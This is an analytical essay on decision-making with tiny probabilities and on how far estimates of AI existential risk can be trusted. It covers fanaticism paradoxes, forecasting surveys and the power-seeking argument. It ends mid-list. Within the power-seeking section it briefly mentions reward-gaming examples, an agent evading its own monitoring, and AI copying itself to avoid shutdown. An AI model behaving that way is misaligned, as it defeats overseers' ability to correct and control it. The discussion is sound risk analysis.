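Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, suggests that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when the probability is one in a million or more. People routinely act on chances that small and consider it prudent. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failures cause fatal crashes on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failures in simulators and plan for them before every take-off. Astronomers look for asteroids big enough to devastate the planet, although the chance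 of a collision is about one in a million to one in 10 million per century.

Voting involves even longer odds. In an election with N voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is between 1/N and 10/N, so with more than 10 million voters it is below one in a million. Many people still think voting is worthwhile for the sake of everyone the result affects.

These examples show what people do, which is not always wise. Airlines may spend too much on safety, but Lewis points out that anyone who thinks so has to show that the costs exceed the expected benefits. They cannot dismiss the benefits just because the probability is small.

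The size of a probability also depends on how one divides up the action. By his rough estimate, crossing a road without looking carries a risk of injury of about eight in a million. A person who ignored risks below one in 100,000 would never look, and over 70 years of crossing one road a day, their chance of injury would be nearly one in five. He therefore proposes asking whether the probability reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing the action. AI safety could pass this test as a field even though a single donation would not. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the risk by at least one in 100,000. At that rate, a $1,000 gift lowers it by about one in 100 billion.

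One reader of the essay proposed judging a probability by how well grounded it is instead. If voting is worthwhile when one person has a one-in-a-million chance of helping a million people, it should be just as worthwhile with a one-in-a-billion chance of helping a billion. And if good astronomical records implied that a new tracking programme had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, it would be reasonable to take that figure at face value. On this view, a probability is suspicious when someone has more or less made it up and it could be wrong by many factors of ten.

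AI safety does much worse on this test than on the first. A large programme probably has a better than one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, but nobody can check this against past cases, as they can with jet engines. Another reader described estimating the effect of a year's research by multiplying five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five were off by that much in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 100,000. Lewis would adjust the estimate for its unreliability and then treat it like any other probability. This seems better than ignoring the estimate, since a badly grounded one may be too low as well as too high.

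### A bargain with the devil

None of this explains what to do when a probability really is tiny. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to find a good general answer. They imagine someone on their deathbed whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years at a slightly lower probability, and goes on making offers of the same kind. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999:

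| Trades | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 5,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 in 10²² |

Refusing any single trade seems much too cautious, but someone who accepts all 50,000 gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value risky options must have at least one of three unattractive features:

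- Recklessness: for any certain good, and any probability however tiny, there is some payoff large enough to make the gamble better. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Timidity: there are cases in which no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory is not timid, a larger payoff can always compensate for a slightly lower probability, and repeating this trade can bring the probability arbitrarily close to zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, which makes the theory reckless.

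Someone who gives up transitivity can accept every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But the devil could then sell them the first ticket and start again, charging a small fee each time. Philosophers call this a money pump.

A different series of trades makes timidity less attractive. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An improved version saves 10,000 when it pays out, except that in 1% of those cases a fault reduces the number to 999. Each further version saves ten times as many people as the last when it works, and one fewer if the fault occurs. After 1,000 improvements, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. A theory that is timid about this case implies that the final raffle is not better than the original, although every step looked like an improvement.

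### An argument for fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the reckless answer. He would let someone die of malaria to fund research with even a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. He admits this is counterintuitive, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

His main argument involves events that nobody can affect. Suppose one option saves one life for certain, and another has a small chance, say one in 1,000, of saving an enormous number. Someone who rejects fanaticism must, at some small probability, prefer to save the one life no matter how many the gamble could save. The total value of the world also depends on the past, including how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley, which historians are very uncertain about.

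The two options can be compared by how likely each is to bring the total value of the world up to a given target. The certain life makes the difference only if everything else falls short of the target by one life or less. The gamble rarely pays off, but when it does, it reaches the target even if everything else falls far short. If the uncertainty about the past is wide enough and has the right shape, a shortfall of one life or less is so unlikely that, whatever the target, the gamble is more likely to reach it. Almost any theory of rational choice requires people to take an option like that.

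The opponent of fanaticism therefore has to choose the gamble. But if they spent years studying the Indus Valley until they knew exactly how good life there had been, they would go back to preferring the certain life, whatever they discovered. They know this in advance but still have to choose the gamble now. They could avoid this by letting the choice depend on what the research found, but then donors would need to consult archaeologists before choosing between charities. Wilkinson considers both results more absurd than fanaticism. In a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, he defends a version of this argument against two published objections.

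But fanatics face a very similar problem. The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of saving 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of saving 4, a 1/8 chance of saving 8, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every ticket saves a finite number of people. Someone who maximises expected lives therefore knows in advance that they will want to exchange the result, whatever it is, for a new ticket, even though the new ticket is no better than the old one was before the draw.

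Beckstead and Thomas show that this kind of problem affects reckless theories in general. Under weak assumptions, fanatics must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. A civilisation of fanatics might spend nearly everything on trying to create infinite value, instead of building a utopia, even if it was almost certain that it could never succeed.

### Ignoring small probabilities

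The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a modern version of this rule. One of his arguments, as Wilkinson reports it, is that people live only once, and a gamble with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of success will almost certainly not pay off in a lifetime. This responds to a standard reason for maximising expected value, which is that someone who takes the same gamble often enough will almost certainly average close to its expected value.

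Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral decisions, so even very unlikely gambles will sometimes succeed if everyone takes them. This argument is strongest when the gambles are independent. It is less convincing for extinction, because humanity has only one future and many people's efforts may fail for the same reason.

The rule also requires some way to decide what counts as a single outcome. A 50% chance of ten happy years could turn out in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable, and someone who ignored them all would consider the offer worthless. Beckstead and Thomas suggest instead ignoring the best and worst outcomes, up to a fixed probability, except to break ties. But even under this version, a chance just below the cut-off of creating 10⁸⁰ lives ranks no higher than a very slightly larger chance of creating one life.

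Ignoring small probabilities can also lead to a money pump. Suppose Ana ignores any chance below one in a million. She has a ticket for a draw with a one-in-10,000 chance of success. If the draw succeeds, her ticket gives a one-in-1,000 chance of saving a million people. The overall chance is one in 10 million, so she considers the ticket worthless and pays $1 to exchange it for one that is certain to save 100 people if the draw succeeds. The draw then succeeds. Her old ticket now has a one-in-1,000 chance of saving a million people, which she no longer ignores. It would save 1,000 people in expectation, compared with 100 for her new ticket, so she pays another $1 to get it back. She has spent $2 and holds the ticket she started with.

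Ana could foresee this and refuse the first exchange, but then she would keep a ticket she considers worthless instead of taking one she values. Or she could make the first exchange and refuse the second, but then she would choose 100 lives over an expected 1,000 because of a draw that is already over.

### A ceiling on value

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. If the limit is M, a probability p of any outcome is worth at most p × M, so it can beat a guaranteed good worth v only if p is greater than v/M. Suppose Pascal thinks no number of extra happy days could be worth more than a quadrillion ordinary ones. A one-in-10-quadrillion chance of extra days is then worth at most a tenth of an ordinary day to him, so he keeps his wallet.

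This approach keeps every probability in the calculation, so people can still take long shots when the prize is well below the ceiling. The cost appears when outcomes are very good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss with two options:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Option B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

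If 10¹⁰ years is already very close to the ceiling, option A is better, because the extra second of misery matters more than an even chance of 10⁷⁰ times as much happy life.

A ceiling on the value of the whole world has other strange effects. If enough wonderful lives in distant galaxies had already brought the world close to the ceiling, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would add almost no value. A ceiling can also favour policies that are very unlikely to help anyone. Suppose the historians of a utopia are nearly certain that its past was happy but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. A policy that helps a few people only if the conspiracy is real might then be better than one that helps everyone if the past was happy, because a happy past would already have brought the world close to the ceiling.

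A matching limit on how bad things can get is even harder to accept, because it implies that beyond some point, further years of suffering barely matter.

### How effects on the far future fade

People who want to prevent extinction may not need to settle these questions if the probabilities they rely on are large enough. Tarsney (2022) investigates this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* by comparing $1 million of global health work with a $1 million grant for preventing extinction. The health work saves about 333 people, which produces 10,000 years of healthy life.

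He deliberately sets a low chance that the grant succeeds. He assumes that if everyone worked only on humanity's survival for the next 1,000 years, they could raise its chance of surviving that period by at least one percentage point. People will work about 10¹⁶ hours in that time, and $1 million pays for about 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total. The grant therefore raises the chance of survival by 0.01 × 2 × 10⁻¹² = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion.

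Its effects may also fade. Humanity could survive the next 1,000 years and die out soon afterwards. Or it could die out and another civilisation could take its place, in which case the extinction would matter less. After either event, it makes no difference whether the grant succeeded. If such events happen at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that the effect is still there after t years is e^(−rt), and on average it lasts 1/r years. Suppose humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life every year. The grant is then worth about

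2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ / r = 0.00012/r

years of healthy life. To beat public health, this has to be more than 10,000, so r has to be below about 1.2 in 100 million per year. Tarsney considers this extremely demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth may be higher than that by itself.

If humanity settles other stars, the value at stake grows roughly with the cube of time. The effects then have much less time to fade before the stakes become enormous, which is why his threshold is much higher in that case, at about 1.3% per century.

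Nobody knows which of these futures is more likely, so he gives favourable possibilities what he considers very cautious minimum probabilities. He assumes at least a one-in-1,000 chance that humanity settles space. If it does, he gives at least a one-in-1,000 chance that r falls to one in a million per year or lower, and at least a one-in-a-million chance that each star powers computers running about 10²⁵ happy minds at a time. These have a large effect on the grant's expected value:

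| Possibilities included | Joint probability | Value of the grant compared with public health |
|---|---|---|
| Space settlement and low r | 10⁻⁶ | 47 times |
| Space settlement and digital minds | 10⁻⁹ | 1,100 times |
| All three | 10⁻¹² | 160 billion times |

By expected value, preventing extinction now ranks far higher. But the grant has only a one-in-50-trillion chance of making the difference in the first place, so the 47-fold advantage in the first row depends on a chance of about 2 in 10²⁰.

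Tarsney suggests measuring this dependence by removing each option's best and worst possible results, up to some probability, and seeing how much one has to remove before the ranking changes. On some plausible assumptions, removing a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less might be enough. For someone more optimistic, who thinks that $1 million lowers the risk by one in 10 million and that the favourable futures are each more likely than not, it might take 10⁻⁸ or more. Two people can therefore agree that the grant has the higher expected value even though only one of them is relying on absurdly small probabilities.

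The one-in-50-trillion figure is a lower bound and is probably far too low. At that rate, Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would reduce the risk by only 8 in a billion, rather than one in 1,000.

Tarsney later proposed a middle position for people who remain uneasy about such gambles. According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about his paper, he argues that a general rule against fanaticism leads to circular preferences unless one gives up some very plausible principles. He prefers a view on which neither the fanatical choice nor the cautious one is always better, so a donor could reasonably choose either. This may not help donors who are unsure which theory is right, since theories with enormous stakes can outweigh the others.

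### Which claims of priority need fanaticism

Strict priority, the claim that no gain elsewhere can outweigh any reduction in the risk, does not follow from fanaticism alone. A fanatic accepts a gamble only if the payoff is large enough, and the payoff from reducing this risk may not be large enough. If extinction would prevent 10²⁴ future lives, reducing its probability by one part in 10¹⁹ saves 100,000 lives in expectation, and even a fanatic would fund the malaria nets instead. Strict priority requires the loss from extinction to be infinite, or to outrank every other kind of loss, however large.

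The claim that preventing extinction is the best use of a donor's next dollar may or may not depend on tiny probabilities. The table shows how many lives would have to be at stake for $1 billion of such work to match the nets:

| Chance that $1 billion prevents extinction | Lives at stake needed to match the nets |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (Greaves and MacAskill's guess for AI) | 25 billion |
| 1 in a million | 250 billion |
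| 1 in 50 billion (Tarsney's lower bound) | 12.5 quadrillion |

The first row requires only about three times as many lives as there are people today, and its probability is ten times Lewis's threshold. A person could accept it while ignoring small probabilities or putting a fairly low ceiling on value. Strict fanaticism means accepting every probability, however tiny, so a person can accept the last row without being a fanatic. But anyone who rejects fanaticism because they distrust very small probabilities will probably reject the last row too.

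The case for much larger government budgets relies on saving people who are already alive, and on chances as high as one in 1,000, so it doesn't require fanaticism. The claim that the risk involves a very large expected loss doesn't require it either, since a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among people living today.

A ban on raising the risk by any amount would forbid almost all research and investment, because nearly all of it might add something to the risk. A workable ban has to allow small increases but limit their total across everyone's actions. If each project could add one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, 10,000 projects could add a percentage point.

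## How far estimates of the risk can be trusted

Nearly every estimate of the risk from AI is somebody's judgement, since AI has never caused a disaster on this scale. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, partly because researchers have asked different people about different events:

| Who gave the estimate, and when | Event by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, if AI advances rapidly | 10% |
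| The same experts | The same, if AI advances slowly | 2% |
| The same experts | Catastrophe of that size from any cause, if AI advances rapidly | 15% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity, from any cause | 25% |
| People worried about AI, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 20% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | The same | 0.12% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% |
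| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |

Superforecasters are people with a strong record of predicting events a year or two ahead.

### The 2026 surveys

The first three figures come from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The 10% applies only to a scenario in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The 2% is for the slow scenario, in which AI is still a capable assistant by then. Someone who thought the two equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would put the risk at 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%.

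The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, but only about 30% if it is slow. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt.

Smaller disasters look much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Some forecasters expected such events to lead to protective rules before anything far worse could happen, so a high estimate for the smaller disaster can be consistent with a low one for the larger.

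The AI safety leaders were 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and half fell between 14% and 50%. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control of their future, which need not kill anyone, so the 25% is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies. One respondent put extinction below 10%, thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely, and doubted that it would necessarily make the future bad.

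Despite these high estimates, the group did not put misaligned AI first for additional resources. When asked where people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources, respondents leaned very slightly towards fewer for preventing AI systems from taking over, while nearly three-quarters wanted more for preventing people from using AI to seize power. The answers are hard to interpret because some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget and others a growing one.

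### Selection and wording

The summit's organisers invited people who already work on existential risk, and people who consider the risk negligible rarely choose that work. The 2022 estimates have a milder version of this problem. They come from a forecasting tournament in which about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

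Wording can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about such questions. But even a thousandfold drop would lower the experts' estimate from 3% to 0.003%.

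Readers can also misunderstand what a survey asked. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on the expert panel, after a critic pointed out an error in how it had presented a question about other people's predictions.

### The tournament and the argument that followed

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and AI a 2.1% chance. AI experts gave AI a 12% chance.

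The two groups agreed much more closely about money. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. When superforecasters were asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, they ended up giving the most to nuclear weapons. They apparently thought AI was the best use of extra money, but not that it should have the largest budget.

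In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. It chose them because they disagreed, and staff at the grant-maker that funded the project helped find the worried group, so the gap between the groups is weak evidence of how opinion divides in general. Over eight weeks the worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

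The Forecasting Research Institute found that the group worried about AI and the sceptics could each summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, giving this median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450. The worried group saw a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next 1,000 years, compared with 30% for the sceptics.

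Much of the disagreement was about timing and how quickly the world changes. The sceptics expected slow change, while the worried group had in mind the extinctions of large mammals after humans arrived. The participants looked for questions that events would settle by 2030, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

### What the forecasters got right

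When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

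Across all the resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did worse than a simple rule that nothing would change. Accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so these results don't show that the experts are right about extinction.

The errors give some reason to raise the lower estimates, because forecasters link faster progress to greater danger. After the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. They had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225% without that assumption. But even a fivefold increase would raise the 2023 sceptics' estimate only from 0.12% to 0.6%, far below 20%. The sceptics also already expected powerful AI this century.

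### Whether governments should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard these estimates of AI existential risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they look for a method that could justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

Insurers estimate the chance of a car accident from records of similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class. Human extinction from AI has no good reference class. The industrial revolution and the extinction of other animals are too different for anyone to predict from them whether companies will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

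A well-tested theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid strike that threatened civilisation, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, where the outcome depends on technical progress and what governments do.

That leaves subjective judgement, but a forecaster's record is almost no help in deciding whether to trust their estimates of very small probabilities. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability of an event. The first reports it, and the second does too, except that they never give a figure below 1%. The second will overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, a judge would need about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion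 under another.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor do not look for biases that would make estimates too low. They place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, because a democratic government has to justify restrictions to the people who bear them.

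One reader replied that uncertainty also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader agreed, but thought those policies should also be good if the risk were high.

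*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies more generally with the example of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, who also had no large statistical trials. Doing nothing is also a choice, so someone has to decide using whatever evidence exists, and risk managers regularly rely on rough expert judgements. Some decision rules don't use probabilities, but a government that ignores the risk is in effect treating it as close to zero.

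How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on the policy. Suppose, for simplicity, that an existential catastrophe would kill everyone now alive. At $10 million a life and without discounting, the share of the risk that spending would have to remove to be worth its cost to Americans is:

| Spending over ten years | If the risk is 0.12% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.25% of it | 0.0015% of it |
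| $3.1 trillion (1% of GDP a year) | 75% of it | 0.45% of it |

The sceptics and the worried group could both support the $10 billion if they thought it would remove 1/400 of the risk. They would probably disagree about the $3.1 trillion, and the case for a long halt to AI development depends even more on the risk estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger against drastic restrictions than against a research budget.

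### The argument that AI would seek power

The nearest thing to a theory of AI catastrophe is the argument from power-seeking. In a 2021 version, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step in the argument by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened. He gave a 65% chance that powerful AI agents would become feasible, an 80% chance of strong incentives to build them, a 40% chance that safe ones would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and a 65% chance that some would seek power in very harmful ways. Multiplied together, these give about 14%. Including two more steps, the permanent disempowerment of humanity and existential catastrophe, lowered his estimate to about 5%.

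Breaking the question into parts shows where people disagree, but every input is still a judgement. If the third figure were 4% instead of 40%, the final estimate would be 0.5%.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the reasoning behind the third and fourth steps. That reasoning relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power would help many agents get what they want, but argues that it does not follow that they will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help most people with their goals, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things.

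Defenders of the argument point out that training can give an AI the wrong goals. One system, rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple. He asked GPT-4o, a much more capable language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad also argues that theorems about power-seeking fail to establish the strong claim.

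The GPT-4o example is weak evidence, because a model that recognises a plan as wrong when asked about it may still act badly during a long task. An agent that evaded its own monitoring to finish a job would be an example of this. It would count against Thorstad's reassurance about moral understanding, but it would be much less serious than an attempt to take permanent control of humanity. Some attendees at the 2026 summit thought developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour of recent models. Others thought the models were already misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's existence if they became more capable.

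Evidence from real systems could still change these estimates. The 2023 sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments, but said they would raise their estimates if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The worried group would lower theirs if years passed without such a finding. Thorstad's objections are a reason to doubt high estimates that depend on instrumental convergence, but they don't provide a low estimate to use instead.

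### Why a shaky estimate can lower a priority

Even an unbiased estimate can be misleading if it is much higher than experience would suggest. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained why with the example of a website that ranks beers. The site treats each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars, so a beer with three five-star reviews scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13 = 3.97. A beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars scores 4.70 and ranks higher.

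Karnofsky proposed treating estimates of charities' effectiveness in a similar way. The donor starts with a prior, a view of how much good such projects usually do, and combines it with the estimate, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. If both follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is

(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

where

- m is the average value of such projects under the prior;
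- s is how widely their values vary, as a standard deviation;
- x is the estimate for this project;
- e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error.

With a prior average of 0 and a spread of 1, this simplifies to x/(e² + 1). An estimate of 10 then becomes:

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

A project with an estimate of 2 and an error of 0.5 has an adjusted value of 1.6, which is higher than that of a project with an estimate of 10 and an error of 3. If the error is always as large as the estimate, the adjusted value falls from about 0.1 for a promise of 10 to about 0.001 for a promise of 1,000, so Pascal's mugger gains nothing by raising his offer.

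This result depends heavily on the bell curve. With a spread of 1, the probability of a true value of 10 or more is less than one in 10²³, so no ordinary evidence could convince anyone that a project is that valuable. A less extreme prior lets evidence change the estimate more. Suppose a charity is worth 0, 1 or 100, with a one-in-10,000 chance of 100 and the other two values equally likely. An analysis finds the true value half the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random. If it gives a value of 100, the charity's expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54. If the prior chance of 100 were one in 100, the same finding would raise the expected value from 1.5 to 4.4.

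The dispute is then about how rare extremely valuable projects are, which is also hard to measure. Karnofsky thought his argument defeated the case for a charity that relied on the size of the stakes and offered no strong reason to think it could help. He did not conclude that work on existential risk is a poor use of money.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a further problem that arises when comparing many options. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate is right on average but has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, according to the reference page *Optimizer's curse*. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should therefore expect it to be worth less than estimated, even though no single estimate was biased.

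The optimiser's curse tends to inflate estimates most in the fields that people understand least. If ten causes are all worth zero, and the estimates have a standard error of 1 for nine of them and 10 for the tenth, the tenth will rank first about 44% of the time, and its estimate will then average about 9. A donor who ranks AI safety above global health after comparing many causes should allow for this effect, since estimates for AI safety are much less certain.

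Smith and Winkler recommend the same kind of adjustment as Karnofsky. Avoiding formal calculations does not remove the problem, because informal comparisons of charities also involve uncertainty and a search for the best option (Coverage Critic, *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, 2019).

### Why a reassuring estimate can be too low

Doubt has the opposite effect on a very low estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound. If A means that it is sound and X that the catastrophe happens, then

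P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about 1,000 times the report's figure.

A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw in a safety argument is probably optimistic. One statistical model that Ord and colleagues cite suggests that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, although lives depend on getting them right. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A second, independent argument for safety would help, since both would have to be wrong.

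The possibility of flawed reasoning matters for the lowest AI forecasts. In 2022 superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. If there was a 1% chance that their reasoning was badly wrong, and a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction in that case, the overall risk was about 11 times their estimate.

The same formula also lowers high estimates. Suppose the worried group in 2023 had given a 50% chance that their argument was wrong, and a 1% risk if it was. Their 20% estimate would have fallen to 10.5%. If the sceptics had given a 10% chance that they were wrong, and a 5% risk if they were, their 0.12% would have risen to 0.6%. The ratio between the two groups' estimates would have shrunk from about 170 to about 17. These inputs are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object that any real ones would be guesses too, since no one can use a model to estimate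 the chance that the model is wrong. Ord and colleagues accept that precise values can't be obtained, but think rough ones are enough to show when a tiny probability deserves little trust.

### When one risk took over the calculation

Climate economists had a similar argument about whether one risk outweighs everything else. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) suggested there was roughly a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, if the world cut emissions only gradually. He based these estimates, which he called "wildly uncertain", on 22 published studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, plus a rough allowance for gases that warming itself would release.

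His main argument, which did not depend on those figures, was that analysts can learn little about extreme events from past experience, so a careful analyst cannot rule them out and has to give them more probability than a bell curve would. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. Suppose each step up in severity makes a disaster ten times worse. If each step is also 100 times less likely, the successive steps add 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on to the expected loss, and an analyst can safely ignore the most extreme disasters. But if each step is only five times less likely, the steps add 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected loss has no limit.

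Weitzman proved a result of this kind, the dismal theorem, for a risk-averse society. To get a finite answer, he had to put a value on avoiding the end of civilisation, much like the value of a statistical life. The recommended policy then depended largely on that value, more than on the interest rates climate economists had been arguing about.

Nordhaus (2010), another leading climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under limited assumptions about the shape of the uncertainty and society's attitude to risk. Otherwise, ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works.

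Even where the theorem holds, it cannot put climate change ahead of everything else. An engineered pandemic or an AI disaster could also have a fat tail, and expected value cannot rank infinite losses, which is also a problem for Taleb and colleagues' argument about ruin. Someone who wants to use fat tails to put AI first therefore needs a limit on how bad an outcome can be, such as the one set by counting only people now alive, at a fixed value per life.

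## Choosing when probabilities cannot be agreed

The sceptics and the worried forecasters of 2023 remained far apart on the risk from AI, and a government may have to choose a policy before they agree. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, call this deep uncertainty, which means that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. A car insurer with good accident records faces ordinary risk instead, because everyone can agree on the probabilities.

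With AI they disagree about all three: whether capable systems will seek power, how likely a catastrophe is and how much future generations count.

Economists have an older and narrower term, Knightian uncertainty, for cases in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives extinction from AI as a possible example in *‘We simply do not know’*. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can even list all the relevant events for the most advanced AI. It proposes that analysts systematically invent plausible catastrophes, estimate the losses and probability of each, and then repeat the exercise.

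### Three policies and three levels of risk

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without agreed probabilities. An example with invented numbers shows how they work. A government doesn't know whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The catastrophe would cost 10,000 points, and the government measures all other costs on the same scale. It has three options:

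- Little action costs nothing and leaves the risk as it is.
- A moderate programme of research, monitoring and safety rules costs 15 points and removes 30% of the risk.
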